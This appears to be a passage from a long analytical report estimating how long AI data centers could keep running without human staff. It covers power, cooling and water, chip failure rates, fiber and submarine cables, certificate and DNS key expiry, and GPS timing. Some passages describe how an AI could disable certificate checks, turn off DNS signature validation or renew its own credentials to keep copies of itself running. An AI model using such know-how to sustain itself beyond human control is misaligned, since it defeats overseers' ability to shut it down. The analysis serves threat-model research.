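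Staff drain idle cooling towers before a frost because ice can split the pipes. *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (Energy Connects, 2025) reports CyrusOne's statement that its staff and contractors did not follow the standard procedure for draining the towers, which overloaded the cooling system, presumably because too few towers were left in use. The article also cites CME as saying that the first attempts to fix the problem made it worse and caused several chillers to fail, and CyrusOne as saying that the site never lost power.

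The temperature inside passed 38 °C, according to unnamed people quoted in *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025), but CyrusOne has not confirmed the figure. The operator restarted several chillers at limited capacity and brought in temporary cooling equipment. The site had two more cooling units than a full load needs, if the "N+2" in the headline of *'N+2' data centre cooling outage causes chaos in futures market* (de Wet, 2025) is accurate, but they didn't prevent the failure. The near-freezing weather didn't prevent it either, although the site's free cooling, which is designed to use outdoor cold in place of the chillers below 30 °F (−1 °C), might have been expected to help.

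Without staff, nobody would have made the mistake with the towers, but nobody could have drained them either, so idle towers would depend on electric heaters to keep them from freezing. Cold weather also stops equipment that nobody has mishandled. In January 2024 several chillers failed at an Equinix data center in Chicago (X4B's *Chicago* (2024)). In *"Hypothetical" Datacenter Overheating*, a discussion of such a failure among network engineers, one participant explained that a clogged strainer can slow the water through a chiller until the water is about to freeze, and the chiller then shuts itself off. That explanation is sound. Another participant reported, secondhand from someone on site, that part of the building reached 130 °F (54 °C) and that the heat ruined two routers.

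### Water, scale and other slow failures

A cooling tower removes heat by evaporating water, and each kilogram that evaporates carries away about 2.4 million joules. One megawatt of heat therefore evaporates about 36 cubic meters a day. The minerals in that water stay behind, so the tower also has to drain some of its water (blowdown) to limit their buildup. If the operator lets them reach four times their concentration in the supply, blowdown adds a third to the water lost by evaporation, and the tower needs about 47 cubic meters of make-up water a day for each megawatt.

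A 100 MW site that sends all its heat through cooling towers would use about 4,700 cubic meters of water a day. An Olympic swimming pool of water (2,500 cubic meters) would last about 13 hours. Sites with cooling towers commonly store enough for half a day to two days, and the tower basins add a few hours at most.

The tank matters only once the mains fail. City water depends on treatment plants and pumps that need electricity, so after the grid failed, the supply would probably last until the utility's generators stopped and its elevated tanks emptied. Those tanks often hold about a day of normal use, which could last several days with no residents using water, unless a large pipe burst and drained them.

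Blowdown is a less obvious weak point. Suppose the drain valve sticks shut while fresh water keeps coming in. The concentration of minerals, as a multiple of that in the supply, is

$$N(t) = N_0 + \frac{E\,t}{V}$$

where *E* is the evaporation per day and *V* the volume of water in the loop. With 10 cubic meters of water in the loop for each megawatt, a tower that starts at 4 reaches 10 in less than two days. At that level, ordinary hard water would leave scale on the chiller's tubes unless chemicals held it in solution. Scale blocks heat, so the pressure in the chiller rises until its safety controls switch it off, probably some weeks later.

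| Slow failure | Estimated time without maintenance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Make-up water stops | Half a day to two days | Calculation and usual tank sizes |
| Blowdown valve sticks shut | Excess minerals in days, chiller trips in weeks | Calculation, then engineering judgment |
| Treatment chemicals run out | Weeks for the supply, months for slime and scale to stop the flow | Engineering judgment |
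| Filters and strainers clog | Weeks in dust, leaves or smoke; otherwise 3 to 12 months | Usual replacement intervals |
| Fans, belts and bearings wear | More than 3 months for most units | Quarterly inspections, described below |
| Coolant leaks | Minutes for a burst hose, months for a slow seep | Engineering judgment |
| Refrigerant leaks | A year or more for a tight chiller | Usual losses of a few percent a year |

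Crews inspect the cooling towers every quarter at a Chicago data center used by the cloud company Cirrascale, according to its maintenance notice *MDW01* (2025). A similar Cirrascale notice covers the chillers. The quarterly schedule suggests that the owner expects most units to run for three months without maintenance, and the site has a spare for those that don't. The schedule does not show how the units would perform after a year without maintenance.

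A closed system with dry coolers avoids the failures in the first three rows of the table. *Estimating data center water use* (2026) describes a design in which coolant enters the racks at 40 to 50 °C, warm enough for outdoor air to cool it without a chiller whenever the air is sufficiently cooler than the coolant. The site still needs pumps, fans, valves and filters, but it consumes no water for cooling and has no refrigerant to lose.

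### Whether cooling fails before the power does

Cooling can fail before power does, since the CyrusOne site had electricity throughout its cooling failure and the Dutch chillers had power when they stopped. But if the grid lasts one day and the diesel two more, as in the earlier example, cooling would halt the AI first only if it failed within three days.

Independent chiller breakdowns would almost never leave a site short of cooling within three days. Suppose a site has five chillers, needs four of them at full load, and each trips once a year on average and stays off. The chance that two or more trip within three days is less than 0.1 percent. Even if each tripped once a month, the chance would be only about 7 percent. But in the failures described above, a power dip, a heatwave or a mistake with the towers disabled several units together, so the real risk is higher than these estimates.

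When the grid fails, the chillers all stop and have to restart on generator power, with their controllers, valves and pumps coming back in the right order. Data centers test this restart regularly and it usually works, but how often it fails is uncertain. If the grid flickers several times before failing for good, the site would have to get through a restart each time. In Phoenix, the second disturbance came before staff had dealt with the first. I think a failed restart is the most likely way for cooling to stop an unattended site that still has plenty of fuel.

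A lack of water could also halt sites with cooling towers. If the mains went dry when the grid failed, the 100 MW site with a pool-sized tank would run out of water in 13 hours, with a day and a half of diesel left. It would need nearly four such tanks to match its fuel. Reducing the computing load makes the water and the diesel last longer in roughly the same proportion, so the water still runs out first. With only 100 servers running, the site draws 5.2 MW, and the water lasts about 10 days and the diesel 38.

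Throttling does help with breakdowns. If each chiller trips once a year on average and nobody resets it, a site that needs four of its five chillers lasts about five months, by the same calculation as for the diesel generators. At half load, it needs only two and lasts about 15 months. Very low loads cause another problem, because large chillers run badly below roughly a tenth to a fifth of their capacity and tend to switch on and off repeatedly.

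Dry coolers have no such lower limit, and they can work in hotter weather when they have less heat to shed, because the temperature gap they need between the water and the outdoor air shrinks in proportion to the heat. If the water has to be at 45 °C and the coolers need a 10 °C gap at full load, the site can run at full power up to 35 °C outdoors. At a quarter of the load the gap is 2.5 °C, so the site could keep running on a day as hot as London's record. In a hard frost, though, a lightly loaded loop can freeze unless it contains antifreeze.

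Some air-cooled halls in mild climates use free-air cooling, which draws filtered outdoor air straight through the building. It needs fans, dampers and filters but no chillers or water loops. It fails gradually as filters clog and fans stop one at a time, unless wildfire smoke blocks the filters within days or the outdoor air is too hot. It can't remove most of the heat from dense AI racks.

Location matters for all of these designs. First Street, a company that models climate risk, found that 79 percent of the world's data center capacity is at high risk from hazards such as extreme heat, floods and wildfires, according to Outlook Business' *Heatwaves Add New Risks to India's AI Data Centre Expansion* (2026). This suggests that few sites could count on mild weather for long, though the figure doesn't measure how often cooling fails, since it includes hazards that would also cut the power.

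At a campus with solar panels and batteries, the power might last for months, which gives cooling much more time to fail first. A system with chillers and cooling towers probably would fail first. Its water would run out within days of the water mains failing, and even if the mains held, scale or a tripped chiller would stop the site within weeks or months. With warm coolant, dry coolers and a reduced load, the pumps and fans could plausibly last as long as the inverters that feed them.

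## Chips and servers: how fast computing capacity shrinks without repair

Even if a campus kept its power and cooling for months, its computers would gradually fail with nobody to replace them. These failures would end a large training run much sooner than they would stop the last copy of the AI from answering queries.

### How the hardware fails

Many accelerator faults occur in memory, where electrical noise, cosmic rays or worn cells can flip a stored bit. The hardware corrects a single flipped bit automatically. It can detect two flipped bits in the same group but can't correct them, so it retires that row of memory and substitutes a spare. An accelerator that has used up its spare rows may need replacing.

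Connections fail too. Accelerators in one server exchange data over direct links, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, and servers exchange data through cables, optical transceivers and switches. The links resend garbled messages automatically, but worse faults need a reset. An accelerator can also "fall off the bus", meaning the server can no longer reach it, often because repeated heating and cooling has loosened a contact.

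Failed power supplies, fans and disks do less damage. Most servers have spare power supplies and fans, so they survive the first failure. Typically 1 or 2 percent of the hard disks in a large fleet fail each year, and storage systems keep extra copies of the data and rebuild lost copies on the remaining disks.

Some faults disable many accelerators at once. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 855 days of error logs from Delta, a University of Illinois research cluster with 1,168 GPUs. Of about 3,000 NVLink errors, 16 percent involved at least two GPUs, and 35 involved all eight GPUs in a server. If 72 accelerators in a dense rack share power shelves, switches and coolant pipes, one burst hose can stop all of them.

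### One failure rate, two very different results

The formula for wind turbines that nobody restarts also works for accelerators, as long as they fail independently and at a constant rate. If λ is the number of failures per accelerator per year, then of *N*₀ accelerators the number still working after *t* years is

$$N(t) = N_0\, e^{-\lambda t}$$

A job that needs all *N* accelerators stops whenever any one of them fails, so the mean time between interruptions is

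$$M = \frac{1}{N\lambda}$$

If 10 percent of 100,000 accelerators fail in a year without repairs, about 90,000 still work at the end of it. But a job that uses all the working accelerators would be interrupted 10,000 times that year, or about every 53 minutes. Network link failures also stop jobs, and *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail within half an hour even if each link lasted five years on average.

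Counting failures of shared parts roughly doubles the share of accelerators lost in a year but makes interruptions only slightly more frequent. An accelerator is lost if it, its server or its rack fails, so the three failure rates add up. Suppose the rates are 10 percent a year for an accelerator, 10 percent for a server of eight accelerators and 5 percent for a rack of 72 (the last two are guesses). The share of accelerators lost in a year then rises from about 10 percent to 22 percent, and the job is interrupted 11,319 times a year, or once every 46 minutes.

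### Checkpoints and spare servers

The saved states from which a training run restarts are called checkpoints. Frequent saving takes time away from training, and infrequent saving means more work to repeat after a fault. The usual approximation for the best interval between checkpoints is

$$\Delta t = \sqrt{2wM}$$

where *w* is the time it takes to write one. If restarting takes a time *u*, the share of time that goes into useful training is roughly

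$$\frac{1 - (u + \Delta t/2)/M}{1 + w/\Delta t}$$

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) gives both formulas and covers 11 months on two Meta clusters. It projects that a job on 16,384 GPUs would fail every 1.8 hours. If saving and restarting take five minutes each, the job should save every 33 minutes and would spend about 70 percent of its time on useful work.

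Restarting every GPU after each failure stops working well at 100,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at that size a failure occurs every 18 minutes and restarting takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves 44 percent of the time for training. The team at Meta therefore divided the GPUs into groups of several thousand, each with a full copy of the model and its own share of the data. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, and the others keep training. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay to 3 minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80 percent.

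A run that can continue with a group missing also needs fewer spare servers, which would be an advantage at a site that nobody repairs. However, the team tested the effect on the model's quality with only 256 GPUs and only for short absences, not permanent ones.

Most training runs depend on spares. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training on 60 servers, with four more in reserve and hardware trouble almost every week. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job on 800 GPUs and found that it needed 5 percent extra GPUs if recovery took five minutes and 20 percent if it took 40 minutes.

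### Records from large training runs

The best-known record of hardware failures comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the run stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of these stops. The other 419 were unexpected and occurred about once every three hours. Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Faulty GPUs caused 148, GPU memory caused 72, and power supplies caused only three. Useful training still took up more than 90 percent of the run's time.

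Meta has since run a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, and Salpekar and colleagues list the causes of 678 interruptions to it. Memory was the largest cause, at 23 percent. Faults in the GPUs' computing circuits used to be the largest, but they fell to 7 percent after Meta fixed specific problems and began isolating malfunctioning GPUs sooner. Solid-state drives caused 30 interruptions, and a firmware bug caused a growing number of drive failures. Cooling faults in the servers caused two interruptions.

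The next table uses the published counts to put these and earlier records on a common scale. The figures for BLOOM and OPT, two older language models, come from *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). RSC-1 and RSC-2 are the clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied.

| Job or cluster | Accelerators | Interruptions per 100 accelerators a year | Same rate at 100,000 accelerators |
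|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 992 | More than 100 | Every 5 minutes |
| BLOOM (GPU failures only) | 384 | 14 to 27 | Every 19 to 39 minutes |
| RSC-1 | 16,000 | 30 | Every 18 minutes |
| RSC-2 | 8,000 | 11 | Every 49 minutes |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 17 | Every 30 minutes |
| Meta's later job | 32,000 | 10 | Every 50 minutes |
| Meta's estimate for a larger job | 100,000 | 29 | Every 18 minutes |

An assumed 10 percent a year is therefore at the favorable end. The last two rows come from the same company, but its estimate for 100,000 GPUs is nearly three times worse than a projection from its smaller job. This may be because a job that large spans several buildings and needs more network equipment per GPU. If so, the formula for *M* is too optimistic for the largest jobs.

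Failure rates also depend heavily on use. Technicians swapped GPUs on RSC-1 about three times as often as on RSC-2, possibly because RSC-1's users worked them harder. On Delta, the H100 servers went 4,114 hours between errors, while older servers went 190 hours, even with the worst GPUs excluded. But the H100s were new and busy only about a fifth of the time, so this is weak evidence of how reliable they would be during a training run.

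A few bad units often cause most of the problems. Delta logged 38,905 memory errors that the GPU failed to contain, and one GPU produced 99 percent of them. One error continued for 17 days because nobody noticed that the GPU needed a reset. Cui and colleagues exclude these errors when they conclude that GPU memory is 30 times more reliable than the rest of the hardware. That exclusion and the age of Delta's GPUs probably explain much of the contrast with Meta, where memory is now the leading cause of interruptions.

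The counts also depend on what is defined as a failure. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a ByteDance system that detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs, about 90 times Llama 3's failure rate per GPU. The system still spent 97 percent of its time on useful training, so most of those failures can't have stopped a whole job for several minutes.

### Which faults need a person

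Many interruptions leave the hardware usable. *Leto* (2026) separates faults after which a job can restart on the same machines from those that first need a reset, a repair or a replacement. Restarting was enough for 22.7 percent of the failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs, and for 73 percent in a separate study of 256 GPUs. Software can also do some of the resets, but people have to replace parts. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, and that many cases needed repair by the vendor. If those rates apply to whole servers and nobody repairs any, between 54 and 78 percent of the servers would still work after a year.

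How long a training run can continue depends partly on its spare servers. Suppose a job on 100,000 accelerators has another 5 percent as spares, or 625 servers with eight accelerators each, and every fault that a restart can't clear removes a server for good. At 10 interruptions per 100 accelerators a year, the spares last between one and three months. At Meta's higher estimate, they last between 10 days and a month. Some of the removed servers would recover after a reboot, so the spares would probably last somewhat longer.

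The software might need help sooner. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days of Llama 3 training on record, or once every 18 days on average. If such problems occur at random, an unattended run has an 85 percent chance of lasting three days without one, but only about a 19 percent chance of lasting 30.

Automation handles silent data corruption badly. A chip gives a wrong result without reporting an error, and the wrong number spreads through the model's weights. Google has estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, this and similar numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers. Each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring weights out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million.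 With nobody to find the faulty server, the run could go back to a checkpoint and hit the same error again.

Automatic restarts can also go wrong. Kokolis and colleagues describe a 1,024-GPU job that failed and restarted 35 times. Their clusters run health checks every five minutes to exclude bad servers. This prevents most such loops, but the checks detect only the kinds of faults that people designed them to find.

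Less automated runs would end much sooner. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training in which somebody had to submit a new job by hand after every interruption caused by an error. Without operators, a run like that would stop permanently at its first error. On 100,000 accelerators this would happen within an hour or so, probably before the grid failed. A well-automated run would more likely last until the power went out, if that took about three days.

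Copies of the AI that answer queries would last far longer. In the earlier example, a model needs five of a server's eight accelerators. If 10 percent of accelerators fail each year and the software can work around the dead ones, 99.6 percent of servers still have five good accelerators after one year, and 61 percent do after five years. If any dead accelerator makes its whole server useless, 45 percent of servers are left after one year and about 2 percent after five years. In a site with 100,000 accelerators, or 12,500 servers, that 2 percent would still run more than 200 copies. At these rates, individual breakdowns would take about a decade to stop the last copy. Faults in shared equipment could stop all the copies sooner. Delta had eight system-wide outages in 855 days, including three from network problems, two from the file system and one from a tornado that disturbed the power.

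### Sealed and orbiting computers

Microsoft's Project Natick is the closest thing to a controlled test of computers without repair. In June 2018 the company lowered a steel cylinder of ordinary servers 117 feet to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands. According to DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*, six of the 855 underwater servers failed in 25 months, while eight of 135 failed in a normal data center that Microsoft ran for comparison. That is about 0.3 percent a year under water and 2.8 percent on land.

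Microsoft rounds this to one eighth of the failure rate on land. The difference is too large to plausibly be luck, but with only 14 failures in all, the true rate on land could be anywhere from about 3 to about 24 times the underwater rate. The cause is also uncertain. The team suspected the dry nitrogen in the cylinder, which corrodes parts less than air does, and the absence of people bumping into equipment. DCD also mentions the steady temperature outside. An abandoned AI hall would have no people bumping into its servers either, but it would be full of ordinary air, and its temperature would change with the load and the weather.

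AI servers give off much more heat than Natick's did. The cylinder drew 240 kW for 12 racks, or about 280 watts a server, while an eight-accelerator server can draw 10 kW or more. People also operated Natick's servers remotely and kept the Orkney grid running. Its two-year run was too short to show how parts wear out with age, though Microsoft had planned for up to five years without maintenance. At such sites, Microsoft planned for operators to take failed servers offline and replace the whole set about every five years.

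Microsoft has ended the project, although Noelle Walsh, who leads its data center operations, told DCD that it had worked. The Chinese company Highlander has since put a 1,433-ton commercial data center in the sea off Hainan.

Conditions are harsher for computers in orbit than on the ground, and far fewer have run there. Hewlett Packard Enterprise kept ordinary servers on the International Space Station from 2017 to 2019. The servers kept running, but nine of their 20 solid-state drives reportedly failed. In November 2025 the company Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100, which is too small a sample to estimate a failure rate.

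The probe Voyager 1, launched in 1977, has run for more than 45 years without physical repair. In late 2023 a failed memory chip garbled its data, and engineers on Earth fixed the problem by moving the affected code to other parts of the memory. An AI with remote access to its own servers could do something similar. But Voyager's slow, simple circuits need only a few watts and were built for a long mission, so its survival is weak evidence of how long a 1,000-watt accelerator would last.

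### Do chips last five years or several decades?

AI Impacts puts the lifespan of GPUs at five to seven years, but one participant in the online debate argued that semiconductors last for decades, especially when unused, and that there would be millions of new chips in warehouses and delivery trucks.

Cloud companies keep their servers for roughly five to seven years, but they retire many that still work because newer chips do more computing per watt and per square meter of floor. Microsoft, for example, rented out one type of NVIDIA GPU from 2016 to 2023. An AI that could not get new chips would have no reason to retire working ones. If accelerators failed at a constant rate of 10 percent a year, their half-life would be 6.9 years, which agrees with AI Impacts, and 13,500 of 100,000 would still work after 20 years.

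The rate probably would not stay constant. New hardware often has hidden defects, and on Delta most of the serious memory errors came during the testing phase. The rate then falls and eventually rises again as parts wear out. Heat speeds up many of the processes involved, and engineers usually estimate by how much with

$$A = \exp\left[\frac{E}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_1} - \frac{1}{T_2}\right)\right]$$

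Here *A* is how many times faster a part ages at the higher temperature *T*₂ than at *T*₁ (both in kelvins), *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and *E* is the energy barrier of the process. With the common textbook value of 0.7 electronvolts for *E*, a chip at 85 °C ages about 3.3 times as fast as one at 67 °C. Cooler coolant and a lighter load would therefore make accelerators last longer. Repeated heating and cooling damages solder joints more than steady heat does, so a steady load wears them less than a training run that keeps stopping.

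The claim about decades is plausible for the silicon itself, especially in unused chips. But an accelerator also needs a circuit board, capacitors, power converters, fans or pumps, and a working server, and any of these can fail first. Parts in AI servers fail often even with crews on site, so I think a few years is a better guess for the typical lifetime of a running server without repair than five to seven years or several decades.

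Chips in warehouses don't help an AI that can only send commands, because somebody has to unpack them, install them and connect the cables and coolant. Robots might eventually do this, and factories might make more chips, but an unattended site would probably lose power first.

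## Fiber routes, internet services and credentials that expire

To keep running, a copy of the AI needs the network links inside its building but not those outside it. The inside links share the servers' power and cooling, so they last about as long as the servers do.

Losing the outside fiber would cut the AI's copies off from each other but would not stop them. However, a training run that spans several sites would halt or shrink, and any service that depends on something elsewhere, such as a login system in another city, would stop. An AI that operates outside equipment by remote control could also no longer reach that equipment.

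### When Facebook's data centers dropped off the internet

On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance on the fiber backbone that joins Facebook's data centers, an engineer issued a command meant to measure the backbone's spare capacity. A bug in the program that should have blocked the command let it through, and the command cut every connection in the backbone, according to Facebook (2021).

An automatic safety rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's domain name system (DNS) servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numeric addresses, were in smaller facilities at the edge of the network. When they lost contact with the data centers, the rule made them stop announcing their own addresses to the rest of the internet. The servers still worked, but no other network could find them. *Facebook outage analysis*, by the network monitoring company ThousandEyes, put the outage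 at more than seven hours, while the company's *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week* put it at almost six.

Facebook's engineers couldn't log in remotely because both the normal network and the emergency network were down. Many of their diagnostic tools also relied on domain names that no longer resolved. Facebook sent people into the data centers, where physical security slowed them down. Once they had restored the backbone, they brought services back gradually, because individual data centers had reduced their power draw by tens of megawatts and a sudden return could have damaged the electrical systems.

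An unattended network would not receive a mistaken maintenance command, but cable faults that cut the backbone would trigger the same rule that hid the name servers. An AI that reconfigured routers remotely could also lock itself out, as the engineers did, and there would be nobody to send to the site.

### The network loses power with the grid

Light fades as it travels through fiber, so long routes on land have amplifiers roughly every 80 to 100 kilometers, usually in small huts powered by the local grid. Networks hand traffic to one another at exchange points, which are switches inside shared data centers. Most telecom sites have batteries that last 4 to 8 hours, according to Crump, and critical ones often have generators with fuel for 24 to 48 hours.

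A fiber route works only if every amplifier hut along it works. A 1,000-kilometer route might have 12 huts, each with a generator. Based on the failure rates in NREL's comparison of generator records, the chance that all 12 generators start and run for 24 hours is about 83 percent if they resemble the best-maintained group, 59 percent if they resemble those at nuclear plants, and under 1 percent if they resemble the poorly maintained group in Hong Kong. Batteries would add a few hours after a generator failed, and traffic can switch to another route while one survives. But remote huts probably get less care than the best-maintained machines.

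Exchange points are easier to study because their locations are public. Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, linked 552 European buildings that host exchange equipment to the substations that probably feed them. They simulated the failure of the most central 5 percent of substations on the continental grid. This directly cut power to only 0.1 percent of exchange sites (counting each exchange once for every building it uses). But the failures also split the grid into islands, and if only the largest island kept its power, 52 percent of the sites lost theirs. If every building had 12 hours of fuel, the industry minimum, all of those sites would go offline after 12 hours. Owners don't publish how much fuel they store. In a version where half the buildings had only 15 minutes of battery power, a two-hour blackout took about a quarter of the sites offline.

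The Iberian blackout was milder than the modeled one. Hohlfeld reports in *When the Lights Went Out* that traffic at four large exchange points fell by 33 to 70 percent within minutes, then held at about the usual overnight level. Most of the drop came from homes and offices that had lost power, while the core network ran on batteries and generators. Hours later, the diesel generators at one large data center began to fail, and that partial failure disrupted internet routing worldwide more than the national blackout had.

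Mobile networks lost service faster, because many masts have only a small battery. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, measured the share of Portuguese subscribers with no signal. It passed 90 percent within four hours on the DIGI network and reached almost 70 percent after eight hours on Vodafone's. On MEO's network, which had larger and more widespread battery reserves, it peaked at just over 16 percent. An AI can do without phone masts, but some solar farms, pumps and other remote equipment receive their commands over mobile data. Satellite links are not a safe substitute, because they usually pass through ground stations that need power and fiber. Madory (2025), in *Lunes Sin Luz*, found that the blackout also affected Starlink's service in Spain.

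If the grid failed when the exchange sites had 12 hours of fuel and an AI's data center had 48, the AI would lose most of its outside links after 12 hours and run without them for the next 36. A campus with its own solar panels and batteries could run disconnected for months.

### Cable cuts on land and at sea

If the grid somehow stayed up, connections would fail much more slowly. Telephone engineers' rule of thumb is about three cuts a year per 1,000 miles of long-distance cable, and digging causes more than half of them. Without digging, the 1,000-kilometer route would have perhaps 0.75 cuts a year from causes such as fires, floods and falling poles, giving it a 94 percent chance of lasting a month and about an even chance of lasting eleven months. Floods can cut many routes at once. When they hit the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul in 2024, traffic at the regional exchange point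 halved, and *Analyzing the Effect of an Extreme Weather Event on Telecommunications* (2025) found that it had not fully recovered by November, six months later.

Submarine cables carry about 99 percent of traffic between continents. Their amplifiers draw current through the cable from landing stations on shore, so a cable stops working when the stations lose power. Cables also suffer around 200 faults a year, more than 80 percent of them from fishing and anchoring, according to eTrade for all, a development partnership. The ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, counts more than 500 active and planned cable systems in *Submarine cable resilience*.

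That is about 0.4 faults per system a year. If faults came at random and nobody repaired them, half the systems would have had at least one after about 21 months. Without people, fishing would stop and few ships would drop anchor, so faults would be less frequent. At a fifth of today's rate, reaching that point would take almost nine years. Abandoned ships would drag their anchors in storms, so the true time is probably somewhere in between.

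Every repair is manual work. A ship has to load spare cable, sail to the fault, pull the damaged section off the seabed, and hold still for 24 hours or more while specialists make each joint. *ITU's Report of the Working Groups 2026* (2026) says that these specialists must requalify every two years, and that the average wait before a repair begins rose from less than 20 days in 2012 to more than 50 in 2024, mainly because of permits. Sofia Connect's *ITU's submarine cable resilience report puts numbers on a problem* (2026) also quotes a median wait of 8 days and a mean of 22.7 from 3,053 repairs. The two sources' means presumably cover different years. Only 20 to 25 of the roughly 70 ships that could do repairs are formally dedicated to them or on long-term charter.

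### Web certificates

Some parts of the internet stop working on a set date even if the equipment still works. Before a program connects securely to a server, it checks the server's certificate, a file in which a certificate authority, an organization that browsers trust, confirms that an encryption key belongs to that server's name. After the certificate expires, the program normally refuses to connect.

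The maximum lifetime of these certificates is falling in steps. The CA/Browser Forum, the industry body for certificates, adopted the change with no votes against (*Ballot SC081v3*, 2025). Helme lists the dates in *Shorter certificates are coming*. The table adds what would happen if certificate authorities stopped issuing certificates. The middle columns assume that owners renew at the last moment, on dates spread evenly over the year. The last column assumes that software renews each certificate when a third of its lifetime is left.

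| Issued | Longest lifetime | Expired after 3 days | Expired after 30 days | First expiry with early renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 0.8% | 8% | 133 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 1.5% | 15% | 67 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 3% | 30% | 33 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 6% | 64% | 16 days |

Automated authorities would keep issuing certificates without staff until their own data centers lost power, so few certificates would expire before the network failed. Shorter lifetimes leave less time before certificates expire, but they also push owners to automate renewal, which the Forum mentions as a side benefit. A network in 2029 might therefore keep valid certificates for longer without people than today's would, provided the authorities still had power.

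An expired certificate blocks new connections but doesn't stop the server. An AI that controls both ends can get around this by issuing its own certificates or switching off the check. It can't do this for someone else's system, such as a utility's control server, unless it can change the settings there.

### Signatures on the root of the naming system

The root zone, at the top of the DNS tree, lists the servers responsible for .com, .org and every other ending. The list carries digital signatures so that resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, can detect a forgery. The master key behind these signatures stays in safes at two sites, in Virginia and California. About four times a year, a group of people meets at one of the sites and uses the master key to approve working keys for the following quarter. Computers at Verisign, which maintains the root zone, use the working keys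 to sign the list again every day.

If everyone vanished, the approvals from the last ceremony would run out between roughly six weeks and four and a half months later. The system has some slack. A faulty safe lock delayed a ceremony by a few days in February 2020 without users noticing, and that April the organizers approved enough keys for nine months because of the pandemic. A power failure at Verisign would have an effect much sooner, because the daily signatures last about two weeks and the root servers, under their standard settings, stop answering after a week without updates.

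Perhaps a third of internet users rely on DNS resolvers that check signatures. Once the root signatures had expired, these resolvers would reject practically every name, while resolvers that don't check would keep working. An AI could deal with this through software alone. It could turn the check off with one setting, and copies of it that have stored each other's numeric addresses don't need names at all.

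Changing the master key is riskier than using it, because every checking resolver needs the new one. ICANN (2026), which coordinates the naming system, has replaced the key only once. The next replacement is due on 11 October 2026, and Uzbekistan's registry, ccTLD.uz, has warned that lookups may fail afterwards on networks with outdated software or a manually entered key.

### Satellite clocks

GPS satellites distribute time as well as position. Each one broadcasts the time from its atomic clocks, along with predictions of how far its clock and orbit have drifted. A control center on the ground normally uploads new predictions about once a day. If the uploads stopped, the satellites would continue with the predictions they had stored, which newer ones hold for about two months, and the errors would grow. The US government's performance standard allows a distance error of 388 meters after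 14 days without an upload, compared with less than 10 meters in normal operation. Dividing by the speed of light gives the timing error:

$$\frac{388\ \text{m}}{3 \times 10^8\ \text{m/s}} \approx 1.3\ \text{microseconds}$$

Many 4G and 5G networks need the clocks at their masts to agree within about 1.5 microseconds, because phones and masts take turns on the same frequency. After a few weeks, the masts would start to interfere with each other unless they had an accurate source of time other than GPS. The electrical forces between the grid's generators would keep them in step without GPS.

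Data centers tolerate much larger errors. A cheap quartz clock that runs 10 parts per million fast gains 0.86 seconds a day. One common login system rejects computers whose clocks are more than five minutes off, an error this clock would take almost a year to reach. Software can also keep a site's clocks in agreement with each other, even if they are all slightly wrong. Accelerators in a training run stay synchronized by waiting for each other's messages, not by reading a clock.

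### Credentials inside the data center

Private certificates may be a greater risk to an isolated site than public ones. The Forum's limits apply only to certificates for servers that people reach over the internet. Inside a data center, programs often identify themselves to each other with certificates that the owner issues and can set to last for any period. For example, one of the standard installation tools for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, gives the management programs certificates that last a year and renews them whenever staff upgrade the software.

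If nobody upgraded it, those certificates would expire within a year. Programs already running would mostly continue, but the management system could no longer start new ones or move work off a failed server. An administrator would usually fix this by logging in to the management servers and issuing new certificates. An AI with the same access could do this, or schedule the renewal in advance. Without renewal, a solar-powered campus could lose the ability to replace crashed copies of the AI while it still had electricity, cooling and thousands of working accelerators.

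## What an AI could postpone by remote control

Most of the durations so far are for the unattended case. In the remote-only case, the AI can send commands to equipment. How much this delays a halt depends on how much of the operators' work is physical and how soon that work must be done.

### Decisions, commands and physical work

Suppose the voltage in some district climbs too high. An operator decides to connect a shunt reactor and sends a command to the substation, where a breaker closes. If the breaker jams, a crew has to drive out and free it. An AI with remote control could make the decision and send the command, but it could not free the breaker.

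The US Labor Department's O*NET database scores the importance of each occupation's tasks out of 100. Its *Power Plant Operators* entry gives 92 to matching a generator's output to the electricity system it feeds, and 89 to acting on gauge readings at set intervals. Both tasks consist mostly of making decisions and sending commands. The *Hydroelectric Plant Technicians* entry lists starting and stopping units, which a remote operator can do, but also inspecting generators and containing spills.

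Task lists don't show how many hours each task takes, but staff counts from spring 2020 give a rough idea. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, reported how many workers some of its members were isolating to protect them from COVID-19. Tallahassee, Florida, isolated 44, of whom 14 worked in the control center and 30 ran two power plants. Grand Island, Nebraska, had six dispatchers and nine operators at a combined gas turbine and water plant, and needed about 20 more people whenever its coal plant ran.

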